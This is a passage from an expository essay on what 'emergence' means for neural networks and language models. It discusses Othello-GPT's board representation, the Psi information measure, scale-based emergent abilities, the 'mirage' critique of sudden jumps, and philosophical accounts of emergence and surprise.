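Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell apply this way of thinking to language models in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025; published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026). They require any claim of emergence to identify coarse-grained variables that still predict the system's behaviour and "screen off" the details below them. Once one knows these variables, also knowing the weights and activity should not change the prediction.

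The paper lists five conditions and says that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that has a short description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation has a new description.
- Compression: the system itself uses a compressed representation to work more accurately or efficiently.
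- Novel bases: the system finds a new "alphabet" of elements in which it can encode regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help with different ones.

The network that adds modulo 113 is a good candidate for both compression and a new alphabet, because it replaces 113 separate numbers with sines and cosines at five frequencies.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the complexity comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complex, as when molecules form a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes in complexity from its surroundings by learning or evolving. Their examples of this second kind include flocks of birds and the error-correcting memory Hopfield described. Language models are also examples, since training adjusts each weight individually to fit an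 enormous body of text.

In knowledge-in systems, the authors argue, behaviour alone cannot establish emergence. A model might answer correctly because it found a compact internal description, or because it absorbed the answers from its training data piece by piece. The more information about the world the text already contains, the weaker a claim of emergence becomes. They sort the claims about language models into three groups and find the evidence incomplete for all of them:

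- Some abilities improve sharply with scale. It is not clear whether the network's internal organisation changes when this happens.
- Models have abilities that nobody specifically trained them for. These may rely on memorised examples or on shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and outsiders usually cannot check because they don't know the training data.
- Models may form internal "world models", meaning representations of whatever produced the text. The authors find this the most provocative evidence, but they cite work showing how hard it is to recover an accurate world model from a network that predicts tokens.

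They are right to ask for internal evidence. A four-entry lookup table gives the same answers as the XOR network, so nobody could tell the two apart by their answers.

Their treatment of training is less convincing. They write that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training is "programming" it into the system. But whether a few variables predict a network's behaviour doesn't depend on how the network was produced. Their own list of emergent phenomena includes learned ones, and they concede that every engineered system has to screen off microscopic detail to work.

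### A network that keeps track of a board

The best-known candidate for an internal world model is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to know the colour of every disc to know which moves are legal, and a single move can change several of them.

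Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network only on lists of moves such as C5, C6, D6, without giving it the board or the rules. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, since the four central squares start out occupied. One version used about 140,000 championship games, split between training and testing, and another used 20 million games of random legal moves.

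The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

The board is a natural coarse-graining of the list of moves. Starting with C5, C6, D6 leads to the same position as starting with D6, C6, C5. The same moves are legal from then on, so anyone predicting legal moves can ignore the order. Shalizi and Moore's method likewise groups histories that give the same probabilities for the future. The game therefore has a simpler description, but whether the network uses it is a separate question.

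To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input and predict whether a square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of units had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network.

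*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry about this result that a probe with its own hidden layer might have computed the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removes this worry by finding that linear probes work well after all if they classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

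A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and White is about to move. Working out a disc's colour from its owner and the player to move is therefore XOR with the answer reversed. A linear probe can't solve this, for the same reason that the XOR proof gives for a single unit, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The network already represented the board by owner, so the more complex probes may have been converting owners into colours.

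Probes can also score well when the network does not track changes of colour, because a record of who played on each square is still right about many squares. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses summaries of this kind to set a floor, and counts only accuracy above it as evidence that the network tracks the changes. It concludes that the world-model claim holds most strongly for the "mine" and "yours" labels. Such a floor also helps in interpreting *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

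### Is the causal evidence weak?

A probe shows that information about the board is present in the network, but the network might not use it. Krakauer and colleagues say there was "only weak evidence that the emergent representation was causally responsible" for the legal moves, so they aren't certain that the ability is emergent. They don't explain this remark, and earlier in the same paragraph they call the representation "causally relevant".

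Li and colleagues tested this in the original paper. They picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and gradually changed the network's activity until the probe classified the disc as black. They then let the network finish its calculation. The list of moves it had received was unchanged, so if it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, the altered activity must have been the reason.

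They made the change only at the latest move, but in every layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the real board. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, using its predictions without the change as a baseline. They concluded that the representation affects the predictions and can be used to control them, at least in certain situations.

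Later work supports this. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the original results show a positive effect even when only one layer is changed. *Emergent Linear Representations* also changed the predicted moves with a simpler method, adding to the activity the direction that a linear probe had found for "mine" or "yours". *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the experiment on models that had learned several versions of the game with different rules. A probe fitted to the standard game steered a model's moves in one variant about as accurately as that variant's own probe. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the interventions to confirm that the representation has a causal role.

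"Weak" therefore seems the wrong word for the evidence that the board representation affects the moves. The evidence is especially good because the edits have specific effects. Almost any damage to a network changes its output, but we wouldn't expect random damage to produce the moves that a particular altered board allows. The remark is easier to defend if "causally responsible" means that the network predicts legal moves only by using the board representation. Editing the representation shows that it influences the predictions, but doesn't rule out that the network also predicts moves from the list of earlier moves in some other way.

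### A bag of heuristics

Krakauer and colleagues also mention that other researchers described the internal model as a "bag of heuristics", which suggests it may be less compact than the original papers implied. In 2024 a group trying to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT found a neuron that applies a rule in only one part of the board. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It makes mistakes when B4 or C4 belongs to the other side, and later layers have to correct them. The group's best guess was that the network works out the board from a great many such rules, though they couldn't rule out a neater algorithm alongside them.

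The transformer's architecture is a reason to expect something like this. A person updates the board after each move and starts from that board next time, but in a transformer the finished board appears only in the later layers, and the early layers cannot use it when they process the next move. The network has eight layers and up to 59 moves to take in, so it has to work out the colour changes largely in parallel. Rules of thumb that are usually right are one way to do this.

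The bag of heuristics makes it hard to give a short account of how the network computes the board, but it does less to weaken the claim that the board predicts the network's moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The second step can depend on the board however untidy the first step is. Similarly, pressure is a useful variable for describing a gas even though the collisions that produce it are chaotic.

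The board is also a much smaller description than the network activity that encodes it. Its 64 squares have three possible states each, which takes at most about 101 bits to describe. The network has about 25 million parameters, and for each move its eight layers produce 512 numbers each, or 4,096 in total. From the board and the player to move, one can predict that the network's top-ranked move will almost certainly be legal, but not which legal move it will be. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the top prediction was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions.

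Similar representations may arise in other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compares the internal representations of seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, trained on Othello. It presents the results as more direct evidence for the hypothesis than the earlier probes provided.

Othello-GPT's ability is therefore a good example of emergence in the effective-description sense, though there is some doubt about how much other details still help predict its moves once the board is known. The ability is also reducible in principle to the network's parts, like the behaviour of any neural network.

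### Putting a number on emergence

Some researchers want to measure emergence from recordings of a system's activity. In 2020 Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues proposed a measure that several studies of neural networks now use. It relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Let V be a higher-level variable that is a function of the units. Then

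Psi = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all units of I(unit now; V next)

The first term measures how well V predicts its own future. The sum adds up how well each unit alone predicts V's future. A positive Psi is sufficient for what these researchers call causal emergence. Despite the name, the formula measures prediction, and calculating it doesn't require intervening in the system.

Two cases with two units each show how Psi behaves.

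In the first, each unit holds a random bit, and V is their parity, which is 0 if the bits are the same and 1 if they differ. At every step the bits change at random, but the parity stays the same. If the bits are now 0 and 1, they will next be either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. The current V therefore gives 1 bit of information about the next V, enough to predict it with certainty. Knowing only one unit gives no information about the next V, because the parity depends just as much on the other unit. Psi is 1 − 0 − 0, or 1 bit.

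In the other case, both units hold the same random bit forever, and V is that bit. V again predicts its own future perfectly, but now each unit also predicts V's future perfectly. Psi is 1 − 1 − 1, or −1 bit, because the units share a single bit and the formula subtracts it twice. With 500 identical units, Psi would be −499 bits.

For reduction, the relevant comparison is between V and all the units together. V is a function of the units, so anyone who knows every unit's state also knows V and can make any prediction that V allows. The joint state of the units therefore always predicts V's future at least as well as V does, and sometimes better. Suppose V is the value of unit 1, and at each step unit 1 copies the previous value of unit 2 while unit 2 gets a fresh random bit. V then gives no information about its own next value, but the two units together determine it.

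| Information about V next, in bits | From V | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | Psi | From both units together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 takes over unit 2's value | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

So if the formula used the information from all the units together instead of the sum over single units, Psi could never be above zero. A positive Psi shows that V predicts more about its own future than the units' separate predictions add up to. Psi quantifies emergence in the sense of absence from the parts, and a positive value is not evidence of irreducibility. The parity of two bits, for example, is their XOR, which one can calculate from the bits.

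*Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2024) warns that a negative Psi doesn't show that emergence is absent, and that emergence is harder to detect with Psi when many parts of a system carry the same information. This is often true of the trained networks that people want to measure.

### Five hundred units and two kinds of compression

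In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) use Psi to follow a network through training. The network has 500 units with fixed random connections. A trainable layer, the bottleneck, reduces their activity to ten numbers, which a simple readout uses to predict the next value of a ten-dimensional signal. The signal comes from one of several systems with only three underlying variables, such as the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system. V consists of the three combinations of the bottleneck's ten numbers that vary most.

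The paper distinguishes two kinds of compression that can make a representation emergent:

- State-space compression occurs when V predicts its own future better than the individual units do. Psi measures it.
- Parameter-space compression occurs when networks with different settings arrive at the same representation. A second measure, Lambda, is 1 if the representation contains no detectable trace of the network's settings and 0 if it contains as much as the units' activity does.

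Parameter-space compression is close to multiple realisability, which the two XOR networks illustrated. Rajpal and Goodman trained their network with 100 combinations of settings and repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

Lambda rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 over 100 passes through the training data, and half of the rise came by about pass 8. Psi fell to its lowest point by about pass 10, then rose for the rest of training and was halfway up by about pass 40. The representation thus became largely independent of the network's settings about 30 passes before it gained most of its power to predict itself.

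Two controls help show which changes depend on the task. In one, the researchers shuffled the target signal in time, and in the other they took it from a different sequence, so the network had no real temporal pattern to learn. Lambda still rose, but only to about 0.85, and Psi still fell but didn't recover. Training on the true target raised Psi by about 115 nats (about 166 bits) more than training on these targets did. The early changes therefore happen whatever the target is, and the later rise in Psi requires a pattern the network can learn.

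Psi was nevertheless negative throughout training, so the network never met the sufficient condition for emergence. Rajpal and Goodman expected this with 500 units, since their version of the formula corrects for information that pairs of units share but not for information that larger groups share. They therefore interpret only the changes in Psi, which is reasonable. They add that the trend depends on how often one samples the signal.

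Only the bottleneck and the readout learn, so the 500 units respond to the same input exactly as they did before training. Psi rose because V became a better summary of the same activity. The rise therefore reflects a change in the chosen description, as one would expect if emergence means that a good simple description exists.

In an earlier paper, *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Rajpal and Goodman found the same fall and rise in Psi. A network with the bottleneck handled both rotated versions of the signals and new systems, while a network without it learned its training data but failed on both. Prediction errors were lower when V predicted its own future well. When V's self-prediction was equally good, errors were lower if the single units predicted V's future poorly. This fits the idea that spreading a representation over many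 units helps a network handle new data, but Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for this.

They also found that Psi fell and then rose in brain recordings from eight rats learning a maze. But the graphs in that paper show Psi relative to its size at the start, which makes it hard to tell whether it was ever positive. If Psi rises from −200 to −100, the relative value rises from −1 to −0.5, and the graph looks much as it would if emergence had appeared. The researchers link the pattern to grokking, although the later paper reports that the error on unseen data fell steadily throughout training, without the long delay that Nanda and colleagues observed in modular addition.

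The introduction to *Invariance before structure* first defines emergence as a property of systems "whose collective behaviour cannot be reduced to that of their components", citing Anderson's *More Is Different* and the paper by Krakauer and colleagues. The next sentence describes it as information in the whole "that is not present in any of its parts". Neither cited work supports the first description if "reduced" means "derived in principle", since Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws and Krakauer and colleagues define emergence by coarse-graining. Psi can measure emergence only in the second sense.

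## Emergent as absent from smaller models

In machine learning, "emergent" usually describes an ability that larger models have and smaller ones don't. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define it this way in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. Size here means either the number of parameters or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

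Wei and colleagues trace their definition to Anderson's *More Is Different*, which is about levels such as physics, chemistry and biology, where the things at each level consist of things at the level below. In a footnote to their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) suggest that for language models the levels can be orders of magnitude of parameters and training compute. But a model with 13 billion parameters is not a component of one with 175 billion. Developers normally train each size separately, from its own random weights. In the scale sense, "emergent" therefore describes a difference between models in a series, not a relation between a model and its parts.

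### Emergent in one sense only

Predicting the next token is absent from every neuron, since a neuron puts out one number and the task requires a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Yet this ability improves smoothly with size. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) calls it paradoxical that the loss of such models is so predictable when their specific capabilities are not. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss roughly follows

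L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model was, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α is 0.1, making the model ten times larger always removes about a fifth of the loss above L∞. Next-token prediction is therefore emergent in the absence sense but not in the scale sense.

Two networks, each a single unit with the adder's activation function, illustrate the opposite case. The smaller one receives only x1 and has two parameters, a weight and a bias. The larger one also receives x2, has three parameters and computes step(x1 + x2 − 1.5), so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The smaller network can't do this because its output doesn't depend on x2. Detecting that both inputs are on is therefore emergent in the scale sense, even though a single unit can do it.

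### Three-digit addition in 2020

The standard example is GPT-3, a family of language models from OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, added two three-digit numbers correctly 80.2 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for the model with 13 billion. The figures people usually quote for the smaller models are about 8 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 1 per cent with 6 billion. The test used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains some solved examples and then a new problem, and the model completes the text without further training.

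Wei and colleagues list this ability as appearing at 13 billion parameters. A score of 8 per cent is far above chance, since there are almost 2,000 possible sums, but a model that gets more than nine in ten answers wrong is too unreliable to use for addition. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends partly on the score required.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train and prompt the model. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models to write out their intermediate steps, and this began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat random guessing, while GPT-3 and another model, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues accept that such thresholds can move. People can also misread a failure at the largest available size.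 When GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM later managed the task with much the same design.

Leading models long ago mastered sums of the size used in the GPT-3 tests, and Berti and colleagues quote these models' results on much harder tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition. Even in 2020, the GPT-3 result applied only to general language models that nobody had specially trained to add. A network built for addition can be far smaller, as the three-neuron adder shows.

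### A smooth improvement that looks like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the apparent jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−loss per token)

and it rises smoothly too. But if an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then

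accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Probability of a fully correct answer | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

Someone who sees only the third column would think that the first two models cannot do the task at all. A small test makes this mistake more likely, because a model with an accuracy of 0.001 has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring exactly zero on 100 questions.

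The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true. As a rough guide, we can still apply it to three-digit answers, treating each digit as a token. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to getting each digit right about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the time. The largest model is still much better, but the smaller ones now appear to have learned something.

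Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a count of the tokens that needed changing to correct the answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. Even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring once the researchers added more test questions.

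Multiple-choice tests have no long answers, but their scoring also has a cut-off, because a model earns a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.24 to 0.26 while the best wrong option stays at 0.25, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that people had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing suitable scoring rules.

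Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose accuracy was still close to random. They thought this didn't explain why accuracy began to rise sharply at the model size it did. Another reply is that strict scores are often the ones that matter, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. In *Position*, a critical review of common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) answer that the jump would then be a property of the score and not something special about these models.

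### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, report that some jumps remain under a score without cut-offs, which suggests that scoring does not cause all of them. They trained more than 30 language models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' scores on 12 sets of questions with their pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text.

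Models with the same loss had similar scores, whatever their size. On eight of the question sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of school and professional exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, at which point a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 per cent. As the loss fell further, scores rose gradually, so the graph has a bend rather than a jump.

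To check the role of scoring, Du and colleagues looked at the probability that the models gave to the correct exam answer. The bend was still there. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). Lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets

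0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that is certain of a wrong option gets a Brier score of 1² + 1² = 2. It can improve to 0.75, the score for guessing, just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. In this experiment the Brier score did fall before the threshold, but only to levels no better than guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in another family of models disappeared under the Brier score, but this doesn't show that the smaller models had begun to learn the tasks unless they also beat the score for guessing on those tasks.

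Du and colleagues propose to redefine an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. Their definition explains why there might also be a threshold in size. If an ability requires a loss below η, one can set L(N) equal to η in the formula for the loss and solve for N:

N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

But this holds only for a fixed amount of training text. A smaller model trained for longer can reach the same loss, so in their sense the smaller of two models may have the ability while the larger lacks it.

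The evidence for a rise below the 2.2 threshold comes from only three training runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models in shorter runs of up to 500 billion tokens, but these all stayed close to chance on the four difficult sets. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and vocabulary, and Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability may not hold on data unlike the training text.

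### Two hundred attempts at each size

Graphs of ability against size usually show one model for each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In their main experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

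At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. Larger networks were more likely to succeed. Suppose a successful network gets 95 per cent right and an unsuccessful one 5 per cent, and the chance of success rises from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 per cent as the networks grow. The average score then rises evenly, from 23 to 41, 59 and 77 per cent, but the most common score is 5 per cent at the first two sizes and 95 per cent at the last two. Someone who trains one network at each size will probably see a jump in the score, at a size that depends partly on luck.

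Zhao and colleagues also replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The two groups still appeared, so the cut-off had not created them.

Successful networks first appeared when the network had three layers or, in other experiments, two attention heads per layer. At those sizes, the networks suddenly formed two distinct groups. Networks with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, although they added numbers of the lengths in their training data perfectly. This ability seems to require a minimum size, but most networks may need to be larger than that to acquire it.

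To see whether this also happens in language models, the researchers took two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news articles and exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10 per cent of the data was exam questions, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The larger model consistently scored about 25 per cent or higher. The groups were also visible in the loss on the exam questions, but not in the loss on the training data.

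This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. The runs shared most of their starting weights, and the low group scored near zero because its models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned to give a valid answer, and is a poor measure of how much it knew.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Scoring probably explains many of the reported jumps, especially for long answers that must match exactly, but the findings about loss and random seeds suggest it doesn't explain all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work of Schaeffer and colleagues had fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

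Theory also gives reasons to expect some thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, and presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result does show that a model can be too small for an ability, however the ability is scored. XOR shows the same thing, since no single unit can compute it. But a unit that computes OR agrees with XOR in three of the four rows, so with partial credit the best possible score rises from 75 per cent for one unit to 100 per cent for three. A network's score can therefore rise fairly gently even when there is a strict limit on what the network can do. Schaeffer and colleagues were also discussing abilities that others had reported in large language models, and those abilities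 may not have such a limit.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives changes to the score, the prompt and the selection of questions. The selection matters because an average can hide different trends on different questions. If three models of increasing size score 40, 30 and 50 per cent on one half of a test and 20, 30 and 20 per cent on the other, their averages are 30, 30 and 35 per cent. The average stays flat and then rises, as if an ability had appeared in the largest model, but neither half shows that pattern.

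The same work also calls an ability "mechanistically emergent" if large models use a mechanism for it that differs in kind from the one in small models. Berti and colleagues likewise look for a compact internal mechanism, following Krakauer and colleagues' criticism that jumps in test scores are not enough. They say that nobody has yet looked for such a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues.

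*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) abandons the comparison with smaller models almost entirely. It identifies emergent abilities with the behaviour that models approach as their size, data and training steps all go to infinity. An ability that improves steadily towards that limit would count as emergent, even if no model ever lacked it. This approach may be useful for studying scaling, but it can't settle whether the jumps Wei and colleagues described are real.

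### What a mirage would and wouldn't refute

Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim to sharp and unpredictable changes with scale. Even if they are right about every case, large models still have the abilities. Havlík goes too far when he takes the mirage hypothesis to mean that the abilities themselves are "rather illusory", since GPT-3 got four out of five three-digit sums right.

Gradual improvement with model size would not show that individual neurons have the abilities. No neuron in GPT-3 can add three-digit numbers, whether smaller models improve gradually or all score zero. The formula for accuracy includes model size and answer length, but no term for what individual neurons can do.

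Schaeffer blurred this distinction when he explained the work to Stanford's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence. He said that bigger models perform better, but that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments compared whole models with each other, so they did not test whether an ability is more than the sum of what a model's units do. Tests like Wimsatt's address that question by comparing a whole with its own parts.

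Showing that an ability's sudden jump is a mirage, and that it actually improves smoothly with scale, doesn't refute irreducibility either. Predicting a large model's score from smaller models is different from deriving it from the large model's own weights. Suppose Broad was right that nobody could deduce the smell of ammonia from its atoms. The smell might still get steadily stronger as the concentration rises, and someone who had smelled weak samples could predict what a stronger one would be like. A real jump isn't evidence for irreducibility, since a network's abilities follow from its weights whatever its size.

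### "Not explicitly trained for" and other definitions

Researchers also call abilities emergent for reasons that have nothing to do with size. Rogers and Luccioni found four uses of the term in papers on language models. One of them, that a model has a property without explicit training for it, can mean two different things, which makes five definitions in all:

| A property is emergent if | Evidence it would need |
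|---|---|
| the model learned it from its training data | A comparison of the model before and after training |
| smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | Models of different sizes with the same training data, and serious attempts to get the smaller ones to do the task |
| it appears suddenly and at an unpredictable size | Many sizes close together, scores without cut-offs, and predictions made in advance |
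| the model had no training data for it | A complete search of the training data, and a way to decide what counts as data for the property |
| the developers didn't know that they were training for it | A record of what the developers knew and expected |

The first definition applies to everything a model learns, and Rogers and Luccioni suggest saying "learned" instead. On the second definition, they warn that a larger model may do better only because it has more capacity to absorb training examples that resemble the test. They also think the model sizes in use, such as 13, 70 and over 150 billion parameters, are too far apart to show that an ability appears suddenly.

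They treat the remaining two definitions as readings of "not explicitly trained for". If an ability counts as emergent whenever the developers didn't know the training data covered it, then training a language model is, as they put it, a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. ChatGPT could produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, but the web contains many records of chess games. This kind of emergence reflects the developers' knowledge of their data.

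A model with an ability for which it had seen no relevant data would be more interesting. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence for this. Developers of commercial models often keep their data secret, and even with open data there is no good method for tracing an output to all the text that might have contributed to it. Searching for exact copies of the test questions is not enough, because it misses near-duplicates. One study found near-duplicates in the training data for about 30 per cent of the test questions in three popular collections, and those collections were tiny compared with the data for a language model. Writing new questions doesn't solve the problem, since they may closely resemble something the model has already seen.

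Small experiments can avoid the secrecy about training data, but they don't settle what counts as relevant data. Othello-GPT learned from random games recorded only as lists of moves, but the moves and the rules together determine the position of every disc. The network had millions of examples of "training data for the board" if the phrase covers any data from which one can work out the board, but none if it means only pictures or descriptions of boards.

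Rogers and Luccioni also ask whether language models are emergent in the sense used in philosophy of science, where a phenomenon depends on its parts but is distinct from them. They think so, because the weights do not explain the information that the models encode, "at least at the current state of interpretability research". They add that the same is true of most deep networks, including a simple one that classifies the sentiment of a text. But researchers' current inability to explain this information from the weights does not show that it doesn't follow from them.

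## What each sense makes surprising

Researchers often call an ability emergent because they didn't expect it, and their surprise can make the ability seem like something more than the network's parts. But the same ability may surprise one person and not another. Information theory has a measure of surprise that takes this into account:

surprise = −log₂ P(outcome, given what the observer knows)

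The result is in bits. An outcome that someone was certain of carries 0 bits, and one they gave a probability of one half carries 1 bit. If they gave it 2 per cent, or one chance in 50, it carries about 5.6 bits, because 2 to the power 5.6 is about 50. If they gave it a probability of 0, the surprise is infinite.

The XOR network has four possible pairs of inputs, and the output for each can be 0 or 1, so the network might compute any of 2⁴ = 16 functions. Someone who thinks all 16 are equally likely gets 4 bits of surprise on learning that it computes XOR, while someone who has already worked through the network's three formulas gets none.

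"What the observer knows" has to mean what the observer has worked out. In textbook probability theory, anything that follows from what a person knows has probability 1, even if the person has never worked it out. By that standard, a network could never surprise anyone who had its weights, but networks often surprise such people.

### Emergent relative to a theory

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated emergence as relative to knowledge. They argued that it makes sense to ask whether a property of a whole is emergent only after specifying what counts as a part, which attributes of the parts one may use, and which theory is available. The property is emergent relative to those choices if one can't use the theory to deduce it from those attributes.

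The choice of parts, attributes or theory can change whether a property counts as emergent. The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not the sum of the volumes of its molecules. If the attributes of hydrogen include "forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen", anyone can deduce that water is transparent, so attributes like that have to be excluded or nothing would be emergent. When copper and zinc in sulphuric acid are joined by a wire, the resulting current is emergent under a theory that has no laws about batteries, but not under one that has them.

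Hempel and Oppenheim also rejected Broad's claim that chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only by examining it. In 1871, more than fifty years before Broad wrote, Dmitri Mendeleev had used regularities among the known elements to predict a new element and the properties of several of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element, germanium, in 1886.

They concluded that emergence isn't a trait of the phenomenon but a sign of how much we know at the time. This works well for batteries, and for XOR, which is emergent only if one leaves out the connections. It works less well against Broad's main idea, because one can ask whether a property is emergent relative to the complete and true theory, and the answer doesn't depend on how much anyone knows.

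They also separated emergence from surprise. A person can deduce a result and still find it startling, or can confidently expect the smell of ammonia from past experience without being able to deduce it from any theory. Shalizi's *Emergent Properties* adds a reason not to put much weight on whether anyone foresaw a phenomenon. Scientists usually invent a theory of the parts to explain something they have already seen, so whether the theory came first often depends on what they happened to notice.

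### A test that requires surprise

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, did make surprise part of the definition. They proposed their test in 1999 for artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and robots. A system passes if:

- a designer built it by describing local interactions between its parts in one language;
- an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in a different language;
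- the link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who therefore finds the behaviour surprising.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, which moves around a grid of black and white cells. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. On a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. After a long time it starts building a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. The ant passes the test because even someone who knows both rules doesn't expect a highway. A robot that follows walls because it both seeks walls and avoids obstacles fails, because an observer can easily see how those two behaviors combine.

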